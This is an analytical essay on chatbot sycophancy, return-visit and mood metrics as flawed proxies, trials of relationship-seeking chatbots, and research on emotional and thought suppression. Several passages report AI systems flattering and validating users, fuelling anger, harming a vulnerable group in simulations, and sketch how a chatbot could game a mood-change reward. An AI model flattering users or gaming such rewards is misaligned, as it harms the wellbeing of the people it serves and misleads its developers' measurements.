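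He rates the advice before he has acted on it. The next day the quarrel is still going, perhaps more bitterly, so he returns to the chatbot because he has more to talk about and expects it to agree with him. His approval and his return both improve the chatbot's ratings and usage figures, even though he stays angry for longer.

In simulations by Williams and colleagues, a model learned to treat only a small vulnerable group badly. An A/B test that measures average satisfaction across all users would probably miss a change like that.

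The public reaction was much less favourable than the A/B test results. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI's most vocal users complained immediately about unearned praise. One of them jokingly asked about opening a "soggy cereal cafe" and was told that the idea had potential. Perhaps flattery pleases people at first and then becomes tiresome, or perhaps those who complained publicly differed from the typical tester. OpenAI's explanations don't give enough detail to tell which is true.

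OpenAI also did not publish any measurement of how users felt before and after the update. It says sycophantic conversations can cause distress, which is plausible, but gives no figures for how often the update did so. The episode is good evidence of a Goodhart failure in which approval was the proxy. It offers little evidence about masking, because the known failure was validation and there is no sign that users learned to hide their feelings. If anything, a chatbot that fuels anger should receive angrier messages, so rewarding lower expressed distress might have penalized HH.

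Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, including nine who were hospitalised and three who died. HH was available for only a few days, so it can't explain crises that developed over weeks or months. Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal report of October 2026, reports at least 13 lawsuits over alleged harm from GPT-4o and notes that the reported associations don't establish what caused each incident.

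### Do return visits show usefulness?

In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025), OpenAI says it judges success less by time spent or clicks than by whether people leave having done what they came for. It also tracks how regularly they come back, because it believes people return to a product they find useful. The company argues that if ChatGPT helps people, they will want it to do more and will keep subscribing.

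This argument is reasonable for much of what people do with ChatGPT. Programmers will come back with their next task if the code works, and will probably go elsewhere if it keeps failing. Counting visits also avoids a problem with counting minutes, which a chatbot can increase just by taking longer to reach the point.

The argument is much weaker when the purpose of the help is to end the need for it. Take 100 people who are each in the middle of a family quarrel, and suppose that 20% of those who settle it come back the next day, compared with 50% of those who don't. A chatbot that helps 40 of them settle gets

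40 × 0.2 + 60 × 0.5 = 38 return visits.

A chatbot that takes everyone's side and helps only 10 of them settle gets

10 × 0.2 + 90 × 0.5 = 47.

The second chatbot has the higher return rate because it solved fewer problems. The calculation doesn't assume that people enjoy being agreed with, which would widen the gap. The result depends on the invented percentages, and it would reverse if people who had settled their quarrels were more likely to return. A company can't tell from the return rate alone which group is more likely to return. It would have to find out whether people were coming back with something new or with the same quarrel.

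If the four employees are right, HH is a counterexample, because its return rate went up and OpenAI withdrew it as a mistake. In a trial by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), the heaviest users also had the worst average outcomes, although this may be because unhappy people use chatbots more.

OpenAI acknowledges that less time in the product is often a sign that it worked. But someone can spend little time in the product and still return often, for example by asking about the same fear for five minutes every morning.

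### What changed and what stayed the same

OpenAI promised in May 2025 to add sycophancy tests to its release process, and to block releases over behaviour or personality problems even when A/B results looked good. The second promise matters more, because in April the company had let good A/B results outweigh such concerns. OpenAI also said in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it would weigh long-term user satisfaction heavily. This should help with advice that people regret a week later, but less with a user who depends on constant agreement and is satisfied with it for months.

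On 4 August the company introduced reminders to take a break during long sessions. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, safety researchers had come up with the idea after the MIT study appeared in March. Three employees said that some colleagues considered the study too small and not rigorously designed, and the idea lapsed until reports emerged of severe effects on some users.

GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o that same month. Digital Trends reports OpenAI's claim that the new model cut sycophancy by more than two-thirds. The leaderboard site Wizwand lists reductions of 69% for free users and 75% for paying users in *Sycophancy Evaluation on Early A/B tests Online prevalence*, and labels the test preliminary. In October, OpenAI updated the model again with help from more than 170 mental health experts. *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) claims that the update reduced responses that fell short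 of OpenAI's desired behavior by 65–80%. All of these figures come from OpenAI's own measurements.

Commercial pressure continued. In October Turley declared a "Code Orange" and told staff that the safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users, according to four employees who had access to the company's internal messages. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that his message linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. Such a goal gives staff a reason to prefer whichever version brings more people back, even if nobody trains the model directly on return visits. HH was released through this kind of choice between versions.

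### The retirement of GPT-4o

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it released GPT-5, but users protested, and within days the company restored the model for paying customers. It removed GPT-4o again on 13 February 2026. OpenAI (2026) explained that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day and that newer models offered more of the warmth its admirers wanted.

That percentage understates the model's popularity, since free users couldn't choose it. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*, estimates that it represents about 100,000 people, assuming 100 million daily users. The true figure may be higher, because Hill and Valentino-DeVries report hundreds of millions of daily users.

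Those who objected said GPT-5.2, the newest model at the time, was colder and less in tune with them. They partly blamed added safeguards meant to detect possible health concerns and discourage the kind of relationship they had formed with GPT-4o. One wrote that every model can say "I love you" but only GPT-4o "made me feel it". Some tried to build their own copies of GPT-4o using the version still available to developers.

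The protests are good evidence that these users were attached to GPT-4o, but they don't settle whether it was good for them. Stephanie Johnson, a clinical psychologist whom Quiroz-Gutierrez interviewed, thought that some isolated or neurodivergent people could benefit from practising social skills with a friendly chatbot, but also that losing it could be like losing a close friend. A survey in the week after the retirement would probably have found more distress among these users, but that alone wouldn't show whether the chatbot had been relieving their distress or had made them dependent on it.

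### How developers now test for sycophancy and reliance

OpenAI's main test of emotional reliance evaluates the chatbot's replies. In the version introduced in October 2025, language models grade them for violations of OpenAI's policy on unhealthy emotional dependence or attachment. The company chose cases that its existing models were handling badly, so the error rates don't apply to ordinary conversations.

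By September 2026 OpenAI was also testing its models in long conversations with simulated users. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for its flagship model, describes users designed to be realistic but adversarial, who respond to what the chatbot has just said. The tests cover mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm, and the score is the share of the chatbot's messages that comply with policy. OpenAI reports that Astra did better than its predecessor in all three areas. A separate test for under-18s also covers emotional reliance, and OpenAI trains the model not to present itself to them as a substitute for real relationships.

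Long conversations are an improvement on single replies, since dependence develops over time. But scoring by message can make a model look safer than it would seem to someone in a long conversation. Digital Trends gives OpenAI's figure for newer models in simulated conversations about self-harm as roughly 99% of responses, up from 86% for an earlier model. If each reply had an independent 1% chance of breaking the policy, the chance of at least one violation in 50 replies would be

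1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 39%.

Violations probably cluster in certain conversations, which would make the true share lower. The score also counts only the chatbot's violations, so it doesn't measure whether real users become less dependent.

Transluce, an outside research organisation, also found progress when it simulated more than 50,000 conversations between users in crisis and 77 versions of leading models. It used anonymised information from OpenAI and Anthropic about real conversations to make the simulated users more realistic. Newer models responded much better to an obvious crisis but still sometimes struggled with less clear cases, such as creative writing about suicide.

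Anthropic had a sycophancy test as early as 2022, which is one reason some experts were astonished that OpenAI lacked one in 2025. Anthropic also looks for over-reliance in real conversations. According to Infobae's *Uno de cada siete chats de ChatGPT pide consejos de vida* (2026), the company's researchers reviewed 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. They found that its chatbot, Claude, interpreted ordinary exchanges as romantic and confidently called users' partners "toxic" or "abusive". Reviewing real conversations can catch behaviour that no one thought to simulate, though the researchers see only what people type.

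Making a model less flattering can make it worse in other ways. On 29 October 2026 OpenAI updated GPT-6 Luna, the model behind free ChatGPT, to make it briefer and less ingratiating. Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos, pero cometió más errores* (2026) reports that its score on MentalHealthBench, a test OpenAI had developed with more than 80 licensed experts, fell from 51.73 to 48.68. The new score has a standard error of about 0.97. If the old score was similarly uncertain, the drop is a little over two standard errors of the difference and probably real. OpenAI's announcement included no comparative results on flattery, so outsiders cannot tell how much less the updated model flatters users.

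The behaviour that OpenAI described in May 2025 hasn't gone away either. According to Infobae's summary of an internal document that an employee gave to the New York Times, about 15% of ChatGPT conversations were requests for life advice, and nearly half of those were about conflicts with other people. OpenAI's model behaviour group had found that the chatbot could heighten users' emotions and gave firm answers to questions nobody can answer, such as whether a partner will love the user again. OpenAI says it has since worked with mental health experts on a test of how new versions handle difficult questions about relationships.

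## A month of emotional conversations with a chatbot

OpenAI published no figures on how users felt before and after the April 2025 update. Between April and June of that year, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, most of them at the University of Oxford and the UK government's AI Security Institute, collected such figures for a different chatbot and published them in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025). They recruited 3,534 UK adults, 2,028 for a four-week trial with a conversation every weekday and 1,506 for a single session. About 87% of the single-session group answered a follow-up survey roughly a month later.

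### Setting how much a chatbot seeks a relationship

A developer can make a chatbot friendlier by giving it written instructions, but users can talk it out of the role. Kirk and colleagues changed the model's internal calculations instead. As Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from Meta, processes text, each layer of its network produces long lists of numbers called activations. A steering vector is another such list, which the researchers added to the activations at one layer. If a stands for the activations and v for the vector, the model continues its calculation with

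a + λv

in place of a. The multiplier λ sets the dose. Participants talked to a version with λ at −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1, where 0 leaves the model as it was and negative values make it colder and more formal.

To find v, the researchers used about 16,000 examples, each pairing a relationship-seeking reply with a relationship-avoiding one. The relationship-seeking replies used humour, displays of emotion, claims of lived experience and signs of personal interest in the user. Training compared how much the vector changed the probability of each reply:

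S = log(factor for the seeking reply) − log(factor for the avoiding reply)

If adding v doubles the probability of the seeking reply and halves the probability of the avoiding reply, then S = log 2 − log 0.5 ≈ 1.39. Training adjusted v so that S is high when v is added and low when v is subtracted.

The method's effect stayed largely stable when simulated users asked the model to change its manner halfway through. The steered model's relationship-seeking score moved by less than 0.25 points on a 10-point scale, while the scores of models given written instructions dropped by about 4. But the vector also made the model more sycophantic. Its sycophancy score rose from 36.9% at λ = −1.5 to 88.6% at λ = 1.5, though the trial used a narrower range of λ. Some of what participants liked may therefore have been the model agreeing with them.

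### What participants did and reported

Kirk and colleagues randomly assigned each participant to one of the five doses. They also randomised whether the chatbot remembered earlier conversations, and whether the participant discussed personal and emotional topics or debated UK policy. Conversations lasted 5 to 10 minutes.

After each conversation, participants rated how likeable, engaging and helpful the chatbot was. Those in the emotional group also recorded their mood immediately before and after. On Fridays, everyone answered questions about attachment, including how sad they felt that the week's conversations were over. The researchers call this sadness separation distress. At the start and end of the month, participants filled in standard questionnaires on depression and anxiety, wellbeing, loneliness and social contact. The researchers combined the results into one score for emotional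 health and one for social health.

The table compares the relationship-seeking versions (λ above 0) with the relationship-avoiding ones (λ below 0). Differences are in points out of 100, except in the last two rows.

| Measure | When | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Mood | After each emotional conversation | +2.5 |
| Engagingness | After every conversation | +7.4 |
| Helpfulness | After every conversation | +0.2 (not significant) |
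| Separation distress | Weekly | +6.0 |
| Intention to seek AI companionship | End of the month | +5.8 |
| Emotional health | End of the month | 0.00 standard deviations |
| Social health | End of the month | +0.04 standard deviations (not significant) |

People who started in a similar mood ended 2.5 points higher with a relationship-seeking version than with a relationship-avoiding one. This figure is the difference between the two versions and doesn't measure how much an average conversation raised someone's mood.

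This advantage shrank over the month. Mood after conversations with the relationship-seeking versions fell by 0.12 points per session, while the 0.04-point decline for the other versions was too small to distinguish from zero. If both trends were steady and the gap was 2.5 points halfway through, it shrank from about 3.3 points in the first session to 1.8 in the twentieth.

The trial found no statistically significant effect of the friendlier versions on emotional health. The 95% confidence interval runs from −0.05 to 0.05 standard deviations, so a large benefit or harm from those versions is unlikely. All participants talked to some version of the chatbot during the four weeks, so the result doesn't show whether using the chatbot itself affected emotional health.

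### Emotional and political conversations

People who spent the month discussing emotional topics ended with emotional health 0.06 standard deviations lower than people who debated policy (95% confidence interval −0.11 to −0.01). This small effect would move an average person from the 50th percentile to about the 48th, if emotional health scores are roughly normally distributed.

Kirk and colleagues compared both groups with the people who'd had a single session to find out whether the emotional conversations had done harm. Emotional health was 0.09 standard deviations higher after a month of political conversations, but practically unchanged after a month of emotional ones. They suggest that emotional conversations may therefore take up time that could have gone to something more beneficial.

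That explanation depends on a comparison that the researchers didn't randomise. People who sign up for a month of daily sessions may differ from people who sign up for a single session, even when both come from the same pool and the analysis adjusts for their starting scores. The estimate for the political group, 0.09, is also very close to the bottom of its reported interval, 0.08 to 0.25, so one of these numbers may be a misprint.

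The emotional group may instead have become more candid. Its members felt more comfortable sharing personal thoughts with the chatbot than the political group did, and the gap grew from about 4 points in the first week to 9 in the fourth. If some of that openness carried over to the final questionnaire, their scores could have worsened without their feeling any worse. The trial can't separate these explanations, and an effect of 0.06 standard deviations is small enough that a slight change in candour could produce it.

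The participants' growing openness also doesn't support the idea that they learned to hide their distress from the chatbot. But nobody was training the chatbot to reduce complaints, so it got no reward for discouraging them.

### Liking and wanting

Research on addiction distinguishes liking, the pleasure an experience gives, from wanting, the drive to seek it out or continue it. They usually go together, but wanting can persist after liking fades, as when a gambler keeps returning to a machine he no longer enjoys much. Kirk and colleagues measured liking by how likeable and engaging participants found the chatbot, and wanting by separation distress.

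In the first session, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones. By the twentieth, the gap was only 4 points, partly because people had come to find the relationship-avoiding versions more engaging. Separation distress rose by 1.9 points per week on average, and more steeply with the relationship-seeking versions. People also felt less understood by the chatbot as the weeks went by.

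Most of the rise in separation distress came in the final week, which makes it harder to interpret. Participants reported whether they were sad that their conversations were finished "this week". In the final week the conversations ended for good, so people might have reported more sadness even if they had not become more attached.

The researchers then fitted separate trends in liking and wanting for each participant. Both rose for 45.2% of participants and both fell for 18.1%, while 13.8% liked the chatbot more but wanted it less. The remaining 23.0% wanted it more but liked it less, which Kirk and colleagues describe as a sign of dependency forming.

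This doesn't mean that almost a quarter of participants were becoming dependent. The classification uses only the direction of each trend, so a barely perceptible rise in sadness and a barely perceptible fall in enjoyment are enough to put someone in this group. Some overlap would also occur by chance. Wanting rose for 68.2% of participants and liking fell for 41.1%. If the two trends were unrelated, one would expect

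0.682 × 0.411 ≈ 28%

to show both. The actual share was lower, which means that liking and wanting tended to move together in this sample.

The randomised comparisons are better evidence that the chatbot's behaviour mattered. Kirk and colleagues estimate that one additional person showed the dependency pattern for every 23 who talked to a relationship-seeking version instead of a relationship-avoiding one, a difference of about 4 percentage points. The estimate was one additional person for every 11, or about 9 points, when people had emotional conversations with a relationship-seeking version instead of political conversations with a relationship-avoiding one.

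At the end of the study, participants could stop or spend a little more time saying goodbye to the chatbot. Their wage was fixed, so staying took extra time without extra pay. Still, 44% stayed, and they had reported much more separation distress than those who left (65.6 versus 35.9). This makes it less likely that the questionnaire answers were merely polite, although people may also say goodbye out of politeness.

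Attachment and engagement peaked at a dose of λ = 0.5 and were lower at 1, where people may have found the chatbot's displays of emotion excessive. The researchers also scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025. The median 2025 model corresponded to a λ of 0.28, which is closer to the peak than to either extreme.

The participants were a cross-section of UK adults who talked to a general-purpose model for a few minutes a day. The results are weak evidence about people in crisis or about chatbots built for therapy, which researchers have tested separately. Even with an average effect close to zero, a small group could have been affected more. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) reports lower wellbeing among people with limited social networks who turn to AI companions for emotional support, though unhappy people may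 also be more likely to use them.

### The OpenAI and MIT trial

For *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) ran another four-week trial with 981 people, which some OpenAI employees reportedly considered too small. They randomly assigned each participant to use text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to have personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. They measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use of it.

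An early account, OpenAI and MIT Media Lab's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional wellbeing in ChatGPT*, linked personal conversations to more loneliness but less emotional dependence. The revised paper reports no significant effects of the assigned conditions, so this pattern is weakly supported. In both this trial and the one by Kirk and colleagues, the kind of chatbot people got made little or no detectable difference to their emotional or social health over a month.

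Heavy use was linked to worse outcomes regardless of which condition people were in. The researchers adjusted for how people were doing at the start, but a breakup in the second week, for example, might still have made someone lonelier and led them to talk to the chatbot more. Participants were less lonely on average by the end, but the trial had no group that used no chatbot, so it can't show that the chatbot was responsible.

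### When studies measure loneliness

Other experiments have had more favourable results for chatbots designed as companions. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues, 2024) found that talking to one relieved loneliness about as much as talking to another person, while watching YouTube or doing nothing did not relieve it. In a week-long study, loneliness fell mostly on the first day, and the reduction then held steady. Feeling heard explained more of the benefit than the chatbot's performance did.

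UBC News' *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) reports a less encouraging trial from the University of British Columbia. For two weeks, 296 first-semester students either texted a randomly chosen fellow student, talked to a supportive chatbot called Sam, or wrote one sentence a day in a journal. Students who talked to Sam were in a less negative mood afterwards than those who kept a journal. But loneliness fell by only 2% in both of these groups, compared with 9% among those who texted a fellow student, according to The Indian Express' *Can AI fix loneliness?*

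Timing may explain part of the disagreement. Ruo-Ning Li, who led the Canadian study, told a reporter that people do feel less lonely if asked immediately after a conversation. Her trial measured loneliness on a standard scale before the two weeks and again on day 15, so it was better able to detect a lasting change.

The comparison between Sam and the fellow students was not entirely even. The review *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) points out that the paired students had met briefly in person beforehand, and it is unclear whether Sam remembered earlier conversations. The meeting could explain some of the students' advantage over Sam, but it doesn't explain why Sam did no better than a journal.

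Students who had texted a person were also the most likely to continue after the study, followed by those who had talked to Sam. Ranking the options by return rate would have given the correct order here, unlike with the ChatGPT update.

### Longer studies and a break from AI

In *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, Folk and Dunn followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for 12 months. More social use of chatbots predicted more loneliness, as measured by a single question about emotional isolation. It did not predict lower scores on a broader and more stable measure of social connection, but people who felt less connected on that measure went on to use chatbots more. The study's evidence that loneliness leads people to chatbots is therefore stronger than its evidence that chatbots make people lonely.

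For *Living with AI Companions* (2026), Zhang, Zhao and colleagues surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a platform for talking to invented characters, and surveyed 439 of them again an average of 12 months later. In the second survey, heavier users tended to spend less time with people in person, and those who spent less time with people in person tended to have lower wellbeing. All three were measured in the same survey, so the results can't show which came first, and the people who didn't respond may have fared differently.

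The best recent evidence on cause and effect comes from an experiment in which people stopped using chatbots. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, randomly assigned 625 active ChatGPT users to avoid AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. The two-week group became less lonely than the one-day group (regression estimate −0.10, p = 0.03), and the difference remained two weeks after they resumed using AI (−0.16, p = 0.02). The two-week group also spent more time with other people.

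Most of these users had relied on AI for work and other practical tasks, not for company. During the break, some asked people for help they would otherwise have got from a chatbot. Participants knew which group they were in, so being told to give up AI may have prompted some to make plans with friends. Still, the result suggests a drawback that wouldn't show up in the mood of anyone's conversations.

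*Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (Shi and Fang, 2026) reports a change in the same direction from a 28-day study conducted with OpenAI. People talked with an AI about personal issues for five minutes a day. Afterward, their preference for seeking support from humans had fallen by 10.3%, and their preference for seeking it from AI had risen by 11.6%.

### Scoring only the mood at the end

In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, the relationship-seeking chatbot improved end-of-session mood but did not leave people better off after a month. A developer with only the mood scores would have concluded that it was better for people, and a one-week test would have made the case look even stronger, because the mood advantage was largest at the start. Training on those scores would push the model towards more relationship-seeking, though probably not to the extremes that people liked less.

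Rewarding the chatbot for the change in a user's mood, instead of its final level, could make matters worse. Suppose a user's mood is usually 60 out of 100 when she starts a conversation and 65 when she ends it, so the chatbot earns a reward of 5. After some weeks she misses the chatbot between sessions, so she starts at 54 and ends at 63. The reward is now 9, although she feels worse before and after the conversation. Nothing in the trial shows that this happened, but a chatbot that people are sad to leave would have more chances to earn rewards this way.

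## Experiments on hiding feelings and pushing thoughts away

Psychologists have directly tested what happens to a feeling when a person stops showing it, which none of the chatbot studies measured. They often use unpleasant films. In 1993, Gross and Levenson showed 43 men and 42 women a short, disgusting film. Some participants just watched, while others had to hide their reactions so that an observer couldn't tell they felt anything. Deliberately holding back the outward signs of a feeling while having it is called expressive suppression.

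The people who hid their reactions showed less disgust, moved less and had slower heart rates. They also blinked more and showed signs of greater activity in the sympathetic nervous system, which readies the body for action. But they reported feeling just as bad as the others. The effects of hiding were the same for men and women.

The two psychologists found a more complicated pattern in *Hiding feelings* (1997), in which 180 women watched sad, neutral and amusing films. Half of them hid their reactions. Hiding made them less expressive during all three films and increased sympathetic activation during the sad and amusing films, but not the neutral one. These women also reported less amusement than the others. In *Emotion regulation*, a 2002 review, Gross notes that hiding sadness, disgust or embarrassment had no discernible effect on the feeling itself, and that it wasn't clear why hiding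 positive feelings had a different effect. If this pattern holds outside the laboratory, people who hide all their feelings may feel less pleasure but no less distress.

### Why the timing matters

Gross explains these results with a process model of emotion. An emotion begins when a person evaluates something in her situation as important to her. The evaluation triggers tendencies to feel, act and react physically in certain ways, and she may then hold some of them back. The model has five points at which she can intervene, which the woman with the unpaid rent can illustrate:

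- Situation selection: she stays out on the day her landlord visits.
- Situation modification: she arranges a payment plan.
- Attentional deployment: she watches a comedy to take her mind off the arrears.
- Cognitive change: she reminds herself that many people fall behind on rent and recover. This is reappraisal, changing a feeling by changing how one interprets the situation.
- Response modulation: she keeps her voice steady on the phone to her mother. Expressive suppression belongs here.

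The first four strategies come before the emotional response has fully developed, so they can change the feeling as well as its outward signs. Suppression comes later and acts mainly on behaviour. Someone suppressing an emotion has to keep holding back new impulses as they arise, which takes effort and doesn't directly change the feeling. Gross (1998), in *Antecedent- and Response-Focused Emotion Regulation*, acknowledges that the model is a simplification, because real emotions feed back on themselves and someone who is already upset can still reinterpret what has happened.

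### Reappraisal and suppression compared

The 1998 experiment tested the model on 120 students in three groups of 40. They first watched a film of burn treatment without special instructions, and the groups reacted alike. They then watched a 64-second close-up of an arm amputation. One group just watched, another hid their reactions, and the third tried to think about the film in a detached, technical way so that they would feel nothing.

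A concealed camera recorded the students' faces and upper bodies, and four raters who didn't know which instructions each student had received scored the recordings. After the film, the students rated their disgust from 0 to 8 on a form that also listed 15 other emotions. The table shows average changes from before the film. A larger fall in finger pulse amplitude indicates more sympathetic activation.

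| Measure | Just watched | Reappraised | Suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible emotional intensity | +2.27 | +1.03 | +0.45 |
| Finger pulse amplitude | −3.25 | −2.70 | −6.08 |
| Reported disgust, compared with those who just watched | – | Lower | No significant difference |

Anyone who rewarded the students for calm faces would have picked suppression as the best strategy. Only the students who reappraised reported less disgust.

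Gross had predicted from his model that reappraisal would also reduce bodily reactions, but it didn't. The students who reappraised may have reported less disgust because they had been told to feel nothing. In his later review, Gross answers this objection by citing an experiment in which reappraisal also weakened people's startle response to a loud noise. That response is harder to fake than a rating.

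The experiment that found that suppression left disgust unchanged could also easily have missed a modest reduction. With 40 people in each group, it had at least an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if that difference was about 0.6 standard deviations or larger.

*Dealing with feeling* (Webb, Miles and Sheeran, 2012) combined 306 experimental comparisons. Suppressing the expression of emotion had an average effect of 0.32 standard deviations, close to the 0.36 for reappraising whatever caused the emotion. But these averages mix measures of feelings, behaviour and bodily reactions, and people who hide their expressions will naturally score well on behaviour.

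A textbook's *Chapter 14*, on emotion regulation, gives the same meta-analysis's results separately for each outcome. Response modulation, the category that includes suppression, changed behaviour by 0.90 standard deviations but had no significant effect on feelings. It changed bodily reactions by 0.19 in the opposite direction from the one intended. Cognitive change, which includes reappraisal, improved behaviour by 0.55 and feelings by 0.45. Response modulation also covers attempts to suppress feelings and thoughts, so the 0.90 doesn't describe hidden expressions alone. Still, a wellbeing score that averaged smiles with self-reports could likewise make hiding distress look like relief.

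The bodily effects of suppression are less certain than early experiments suggested. Zaehringer, Jennen-Steinmetz and colleagues (2020), in *Psychophysiological Effects of Downregulating Negative Emotions*, reviewed 78 studies and found that suppression had small and highly inconsistent effects on measures such as heart rate and sweating. Suppression raised heart rate in some experiments, lowered it in others, and made no difference in the rest. A developer therefore couldn't rely on a pulse sensor to tell whether someone was calm or hiding distress.

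### Evidence that hiding a feeling weakens it

Many early experiments compared different groups of people. Comparing the same person under different instructions removes much of the variation between individuals, which makes small effects easier to detect. Jones, Isaacowitz and Ayduk took this approach in *Conceal and Don't Feel as Much?* (2024) and found that hiding expressions reduced negative feelings.

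*Expressive suppression can effectively reduce negative emotions under specific conditions* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2024) describes a first study that reanalysed data from 163 people aged 18 to 88. Participants looked at unpleasant pictures and moved a slider to show how bad they felt. They reported feeling less bad when hiding their expressions than when trying to reduce the feeling in whatever way they liked.

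In the second study, 234 undergraduates either hid their expressions, reappraised the pictures or responded naturally, and rated their feelings after each picture. The researchers worded the instructions for hiding expressions to avoid asking people to change how they felt. Hiding expressions again reduced negative feelings, whether the pictures were mild, moderate or intense. Reappraisal reduced them more in both studies.

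This is good evidence against the claim that suppression never changes negative feelings. The second sample was larger than any in the early film experiments, and the two studies used different comparison conditions. *Habitual Aerobic Exercise Is Associated with Reduced Negative Emotional Elicitation* also found less negative feeling during suppression, and suggests a plausible mechanism in which people who concentrate on controlling their faces pay less attention to their feelings. Suppression would then work partly as distraction, which had an effect of 0.27 in the meta-analysis by Webb and colleagues.

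A rating is also a way of showing a feeling, though, so someone who is hiding her reactions may move the slider a little less, especially if she has to hide and rate at the same time. Rating each picture afterwards makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out. Pictures on a screen are also easier to cope with than a conversation or a debt, and Kara-Yakoubian reports that the researchers acknowledge this limit.

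Experiments closer to everyday life have had less favourable results. In *Expressive Suppression Within Task-Oriented Dyads*, pairs of people worked on a task together, and those told to hide their feelings reported about as much negative emotion as those who were not. In *Differences in the effect of adolescents’ strategies for expressing academic emotions*, suppression weakened adolescents' positive feelings about school but not their negative ones. Expressing the negative feelings reduced them, although talking about distress can also prolong it.

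### People who habitually hide their feelings

These experiments measured effects over minutes. *Individual Differences in Two Emotion Regulation Processes* (Gross and John, 2003) introduced a questionnaire to measure habitual suppression, with statements such as "I keep my emotions to myself". People who scored high on suppression reported more negative emotion, less positive emotion and lower wellbeing than low scorers.

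The results are correlations, so they don't show that the habit of hiding feelings made people unhappy. People with more distress have more to hide, and someone in an unhappy marriage or a job that requires constant cheer may have good reasons to hide it. But the correlation makes it risky to treat habitual composure as a sign that someone is well.

The risk of habitually hiding feelings, known as suppression, may depend on culture. *Emotion regulation and mental health across cultures* (2025) combined 249 articles covering about 150,000 people in 37 countries and regions. The link between habitual suppression and poor mental health was stronger in competitive cultures, in cultures that give people more freedom to indulge their desires, and in younger samples. Suppression may be less a sign of trouble in countries where hiding feelings is ordinary good manners.

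*Differences and similarities in the use of nine emotion regulation strategies*, a meta-analysis, found that East Asian participants used suppression more than Western participants, by 0.29 standard deviations. If scores are normally distributed, the average East Asian participant would score higher than about 61% of Western participants. That difference is too small to predict much about an individual user, but it could bias a comparison of chatbot users in Tokyo and Toronto if the developer took fewer complaints to mean less suffering.

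### The white bear

Thought suppression means trying not to think about something. It can go wrong in a different way from hiding an expression, because a person has to remember what she is trying not to think about.

In 1987, Daniel Wegner, an American psychologist, and his colleagues introduced the best-known experiment on suppressing thoughts. One group tries not to think of a white bear while another group thinks of one. Then both groups think of the bear, and the researchers compare how often it comes to mind. Psychologists call it a rebound if the group that suppressed the thought earlier now has it more often than the other group.

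Wegner later proposed that thought suppression involves two mental processes. An operating process deliberately looks for other things to think about, which takes effort. A monitoring process automatically checks whether the unwanted thought has returned, which takes very little. Normally the operating process fills the mind with distractions, but if the person is tired, stressed or busy, it falters while the monitoring process keeps searching for the thought. She may then think of the bear more often while still trying to avoid it, an effect called immediate enhancement.

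The delayed rebound has a different explanation. While trying to avoid thinking about the white bear, a person might turn her attention to the computer on her desk. She comes to associate the computer with the bear, so it later reminds her of the bear.

Wang, Hagger and Chatzisarantis (2020), in *Ironic Effects of Thought Suppression*, combined 31 studies to test both effects. They compared people who suppressed a thought with people who deliberately concentrated on it, again in standard deviations:

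| Effect | Difference | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| During suppression, without a second task | −1.38 | −1.84 to −0.93 |
| During suppression, with a second task such as memorising digits | +0.34 | +0.07 to +0.61 |
| After suppression (rebound) | +0.19 | +0.02 to +0.35 |

The −1.38 means that people who could concentrate on suppressing a thought had it far less often than people who were trying to have it. This isn't very surprising, and it doesn't show whether suppression works better than leaving the thought alone. When people also had a second task, suppression backfired, as Wegner had predicted. Stress could have the same effect, so suppression may fail when someone most wants it to work.

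The rebound was small and was no longer statistically significant after a correction for the tendency of small studies to report larger effects. Wang and colleagues warn that this correction can be imprecise when results vary as much as these did. An earlier meta-analysis, *Paradoxical effects of thought suppression* (2001), had found a small to moderate rebound. The rebound was no larger in people with clinical diagnoses, although only a few studies included them.

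Laboratory rebounds are therefore weak evidence for the popular idea that pushing a worry away always makes it stronger. Purdon (2020), in *Thought Suppression*, argues that persistent unwanted thoughts may be better understood as threats inside the mind than as the result of failed suppression. On this view, the woman may keep thinking about her arrears because they frighten her, whether or not she tries to avoid the thought.

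### Training people to stop unwanted thoughts

Therapists often advise against suppressing distressing thoughts because the thoughts may rebound. Mamat and Anderson (2023), in *Improving mental health by training the suppression of unwanted thoughts*, tested the opposite advice during the COVID-19 pandemic. They trained 120 adults in 16 countries online for three days, some to suppress their fears and others to suppress neutral thoughts.

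The suppressed fears became less vivid and caused less anxiety, and people remembered them less well. The fears did not become more frequent or intense. After the training, participants reported less anxiety, negative feeling and depression, and the improvement in depression was still there three months later. People with high trait anxiety (a general tendency to be anxious) or pandemic-related post-traumatic stress benefited most.

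*Reconsidering thought suppression and ironic processing*, a later discussion of the trial, adds that participants who probably had post-traumatic stress disorder kept their gains for three months only if they had practised on negative thoughts. This helps answer the objection that any training would have cheered people up. More than 80% of participants said they had kept using the technique in their own lives.

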